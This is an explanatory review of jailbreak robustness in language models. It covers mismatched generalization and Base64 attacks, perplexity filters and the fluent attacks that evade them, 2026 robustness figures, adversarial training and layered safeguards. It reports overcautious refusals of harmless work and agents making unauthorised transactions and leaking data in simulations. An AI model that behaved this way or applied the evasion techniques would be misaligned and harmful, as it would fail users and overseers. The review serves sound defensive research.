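Developers first train a model on an enormous variety of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. Wei and colleagues argued that this leaves the model with many abilities the safety training didn't cover, a problem they called *mismatched generalization*. If a harmful request relies on one of those abilities, the model may understand it but not refuse it.

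Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in this form, probably because Base64 is common on the web, and it answered some that it would have refused in plain English. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the reply addressed the original request. They marked fluent replies about something else as unclear.

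An input can therefore be out-of-distribution for the safety training but ordinary for the original training. A detector that measures distance from natural text may not flag such a request, even though the model fails to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues described a second kind of failure, *competing objectives*, in which an attacker exploits the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. This doesn't require unusual text. They built attacks based on both kinds of failure and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests from the developers' own safety tests and 317 new ones that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when worded plainly. The attacks succeeded on over 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' tests.

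Those models are long out of date, but the paper also predicted that the gap could widen in later, larger models, which learn to read more formats and languages, unless safety training expands too. Whether it widens depends on how far refusals carry over to kinds of request that were not in the safety examples.

Some recent evidence suggests that the effects of safety training don't carry over far enough to unfamiliar inputs. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combined attack techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination, and takes the results as support for mismatched generalization. But combining attacks may also put more pressure on the model to be helpful, so this test does not cleanly separate mismatched generalization from a conflict between helpfulness and safety. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024),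 a survey, applies both explanations to models that take images, where there are even more kinds of input to cover. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for particular failures insufficiently understood and tries to refine the theory by mapping which domains each stage of training covers.

OpenAI's results are the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against attacks written by other AI models, then tested it on prompts, half of which came from an attacker not used in training. Refusal rates were high. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. So refusals can generalise to new attackers, at least when training includes many varied attacks. However, the attackers all came from one company's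 programme, and their attacks may share patterns that an outsider's would not.

Refusals can also disappear from one version to the next while ability stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of OpenAI's next flagship before its release in November. With the separate biological filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused the same requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The early variant's failure to refuse may have had nothing to do with unusual inputs.

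### Filtering out improbable text

If attacks were always strange, a service could simply block strange inputs. The usual method is a *perplexity filter*. A language model reads the prompt and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt with N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold.

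Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short piece of nonsense. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 3, and 20 nonsense tokens, each with 11. The average is 3.8, which gives a perplexity of 45, while the ordinary part alone has a perplexity of 20. Many harmless prompts also score 45. A *windowed* filter computes the perplexity of short stretches instead, and a stretch containing only the nonsense would score about 60,000.

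Such filters work well against the nonsense strings that automated searches find. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), both versions caught every string from the search program but also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. At that rate, if 100 of a million prompts were attacks, the filter would catch all 100 and block about 100,000 harmless prompts.

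The false alarms also affect some users more than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so no single threshold suits every subject. Bad spelling and languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data should cause the same problem. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, mistyping 5 per cent of the characters multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by about nine. Windowed filters may wrongly block long documents more often, because each extra window is another chance to cross the threshold. If each window had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a document with 50 windows would be blocked 39 per cent of the time.

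Scores based on activations have this difficulty too, since the energy score ranked Shakespeare as stranger than badly mistyped stories. In favour of perplexity filters, the Gemini paper notes that a model already computes the probabilities they need, so a well-built filter might add almost no overhead.

### Attacks that read as ordinary text

The more serious objection is that many successful attacks are fluent. A persuasive paragraph of normal English is on-manifold as a string of tokens, and there is no obvious reason for its activations to be unusual.

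*AutoDAN* (2023) showed early on that an automated method can produce attacks readable enough to evade perplexity filters. The text it added to prompts had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126. Because the attacks are more predictable than what people type, lowering a filter's threshold tends to block normal prompts before it blocks attacks. To bring the attack's success rate below 60 per cent, a filter would have had to block more than 90 per cent of normal prompts.

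*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) compared four attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including a token-by-token search called GCG, and then removed the 20 per cent of all prompts with the highest perplexity:

| Attack method | Prompts that passed the filter | Successful attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 213 | 61 |
| AutoDAN | 1,038 | 419 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1,038 | 413 |
| RefDiv | 1,039 | 444 |

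Nearly all the removed prompts came from GCG. The other three methods lost almost nothing.

Attackers can also adapt to a filter once they know about it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied malicious documents planted where a model would retrieve them. These documents initially had higher perplexity than clean ones, but a simple change lowered it to 14.4, below the clean average. The paper concludes that perplexity filtering is inadequate as a main defence.

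A filter for improbable text is still worth using against nonsense strings if the operator can tolerate the false alarms. It does not detect harmful intent, so it won't stop an attacker who can persuade the model with a paragraph of ordinary prose.

### Robustness figures for current models

Published results from 2026 show large improvements, though the tests differ so much that their numbers are hard to compare.

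GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from how OpenAI chooses its prompts. According to the system card, attackers wrote its fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models are bound to do worse on them. The tests also exclude the filters that surround the model in normal use.

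The results for prompt injection were better still. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 18. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol matched it on direct injections but resisted only 97.13 per cent of indirect ones (Cross 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Sol's failure rate on indirect injections was about 14 times Astra's, and businesses often choose the cheaper model for jobs like reading thousands of web pages.

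An external test found a threefold improvement, compared with 18-fold in OpenAI's internal test. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from two of its 2026 contests. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, with goals such as stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one attack would work within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal test uses the same kind of automated attacker as its training does, which may explain some of the difference, and people had already selected the contest attacks.

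How much an attacker would gain from further attempts also depends on how the successes behind the 8.5 per cent figure are spread across scenarios. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, each attempt would work about 0.6 per cent of the time, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed. If the model always failed on 8.5 per cent of the scenarios and never on the rest, further attempts would gain nothing. The truth is presumably in between, and an operator would need the results for each scenario to know where.

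Anthropic's documents from the same year report progress but give fewer directly comparable figures. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In September, it reported that the successor, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusals after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

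*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a larger outside study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The paper concludes that even the best-tested models still fail under sustained automated attack. One of the campaigns was only partially run against Fable 5, so the vulnerability found in that model is a minimum.

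0DIN, a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks, tested its catalogue on three successive Claude models. 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is too low because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing the test. Newer models also have an advantage in this kind of test because their developers have had time to train against known attacks, and the catalogue doesn't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

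People do not fully agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a jailbreak, without checking its accuracy. A developer worried about serious harm might count only replies that would help someone cause it, and would then report a much lower jailbreak rate from the same transcripts.

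### Right once and right every time

An attack success rate that allows several attempts is one measure of worst-case reliability. Kelly and colleagues applied a similar idea to harmless questions. They wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in each family test the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. One family asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The questions cover counting, following rules, simple logic and reading images. At least three out of four people had solved the first question in every family.

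Each model answered each question six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six correct answers give 1, but five give only 5/15, so a single mistake cuts the score to a third. Multiplying the scores of the four variants gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. A selection of the results:

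| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on single tries and averaged 86 per cent on the strictest measure. If their mistakes had been spread at random over all questions and tries, 97 per cent accuracy would have given a score of only about 60 per cent (0.97^16 is 0.61). If every mistake had instead fallen on questions the model always gets wrong, with at most one such question per family, the score would have been about 87 per cent. The models are close to this second case, so they fail reliably on a few questions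 and answer nearly all the others correctly every time.

Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When a top-12 model made any mistakes in a family, it usually made them on just one of the four variants. Many models often failed the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Having another company's model check the first model's answer would not have helped much there.

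These questions are natural inputs that nobody designed for an attack. But the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and on families without images the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strictest measure.

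An operator can use average accuracy to estimate how many errors ordinary customers will encounter and what it will cost to fix them. A service that answers 100,000 questions a day at 97 per cent accuracy should plan for about 3,000 wrong answers. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for security, because an attacker chooses the input and can try again. Someone who finds one question the model always gets wrong can send it every time. Even a test that requires 16 correct answers in a row is milder than the worst case, because an attacker can choose from far more than four variants.

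### Adversarial training

The most direct response is to find attacks and train the model to resist them. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and credits it for much of Astra's resistance to injections. Such training may also teach the model to refuse too much. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. This trade-off is avoidable, since OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

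Developers also have to repeat and check the training for each new model, as the missing refusals in the early GPT-6.2 variant show. The training mostly covers attacks that a person or program has already found.

Giving a model more time to reason helps with ordinary mistakes. Between its low and high settings, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent, but its average reasoning grew from 29 tokens to 6,616. Nearly all the improvement was on text and symbols. The score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision tasks.

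### Layers of safeguards

Developers of the leading models no longer rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also uses automatic classifiers to check conversations and later investigates suspicious accounts. If a model refuses 91.5 per cent of attacks and a classifier stops 90 per cent of the rest, fewer than 1 per cent get through. This assumes the two fail independently, but an attack disguised well enough to get past one may well get past the other.

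Wei and colleagues argued that a safeguard has to be as capable as the model it protects. A simple classifier that can't decode Base64 would miss a harmful request that the model can decode. Some of OpenAI's newer classifiers work on the model's activations, which might help because the activations may already represent the meaning of a disguised request by the middle layers. These classifiers look for signs of misuse rather than unusual text, so fluency alone doesn't let an attack escape them.

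SecureBio's test shows the value of a second layer of safeguards. The early GPT-6.2 variant without filters answered requests it should have refused, but every variant with the full production safeguards refused them.

The main drawback of safeguards is their effect on legitimate users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass risky questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these take effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the next version, which scored 5.1 points lower with safeguards on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because tasks unrelated to cyberattacks triggered them. The same post notes that every successful break in Anthropic's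 attack tests happened on the fallback model, so passing a request to a weaker model can move the vulnerability instead of removing it.

Refusals also reduced some models' scores on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Every question was harmless, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 per cent of the time, which lowered its score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points.

### Declining to answer and asking first

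A model could also say it is unsure, or stop and ask. Kang, Wallace and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make "I don't know" the default answer to unfamiliar questions. That would be much safer than a plausible guess when the input is damaged or meaningless.

Making the model abstain at the right moments is harder. An attacker can target the confidence that a model states in words, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such attacks. Checking whether repeated answers agree would catch the unstable mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*. But across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and this check would miss many of those.

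For systems that act on a user's behalf, the operator can instead require approval before risky steps, however confident the model is. OpenAI tested such a rule in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but its data-leak rate did not improve (4.3 per cent without the rule and 4.5 with it). The rule depends on the model recognising that a step is risky, and each request for approval takes the user's time. A user who gets many requests may also start approving them without reading them.
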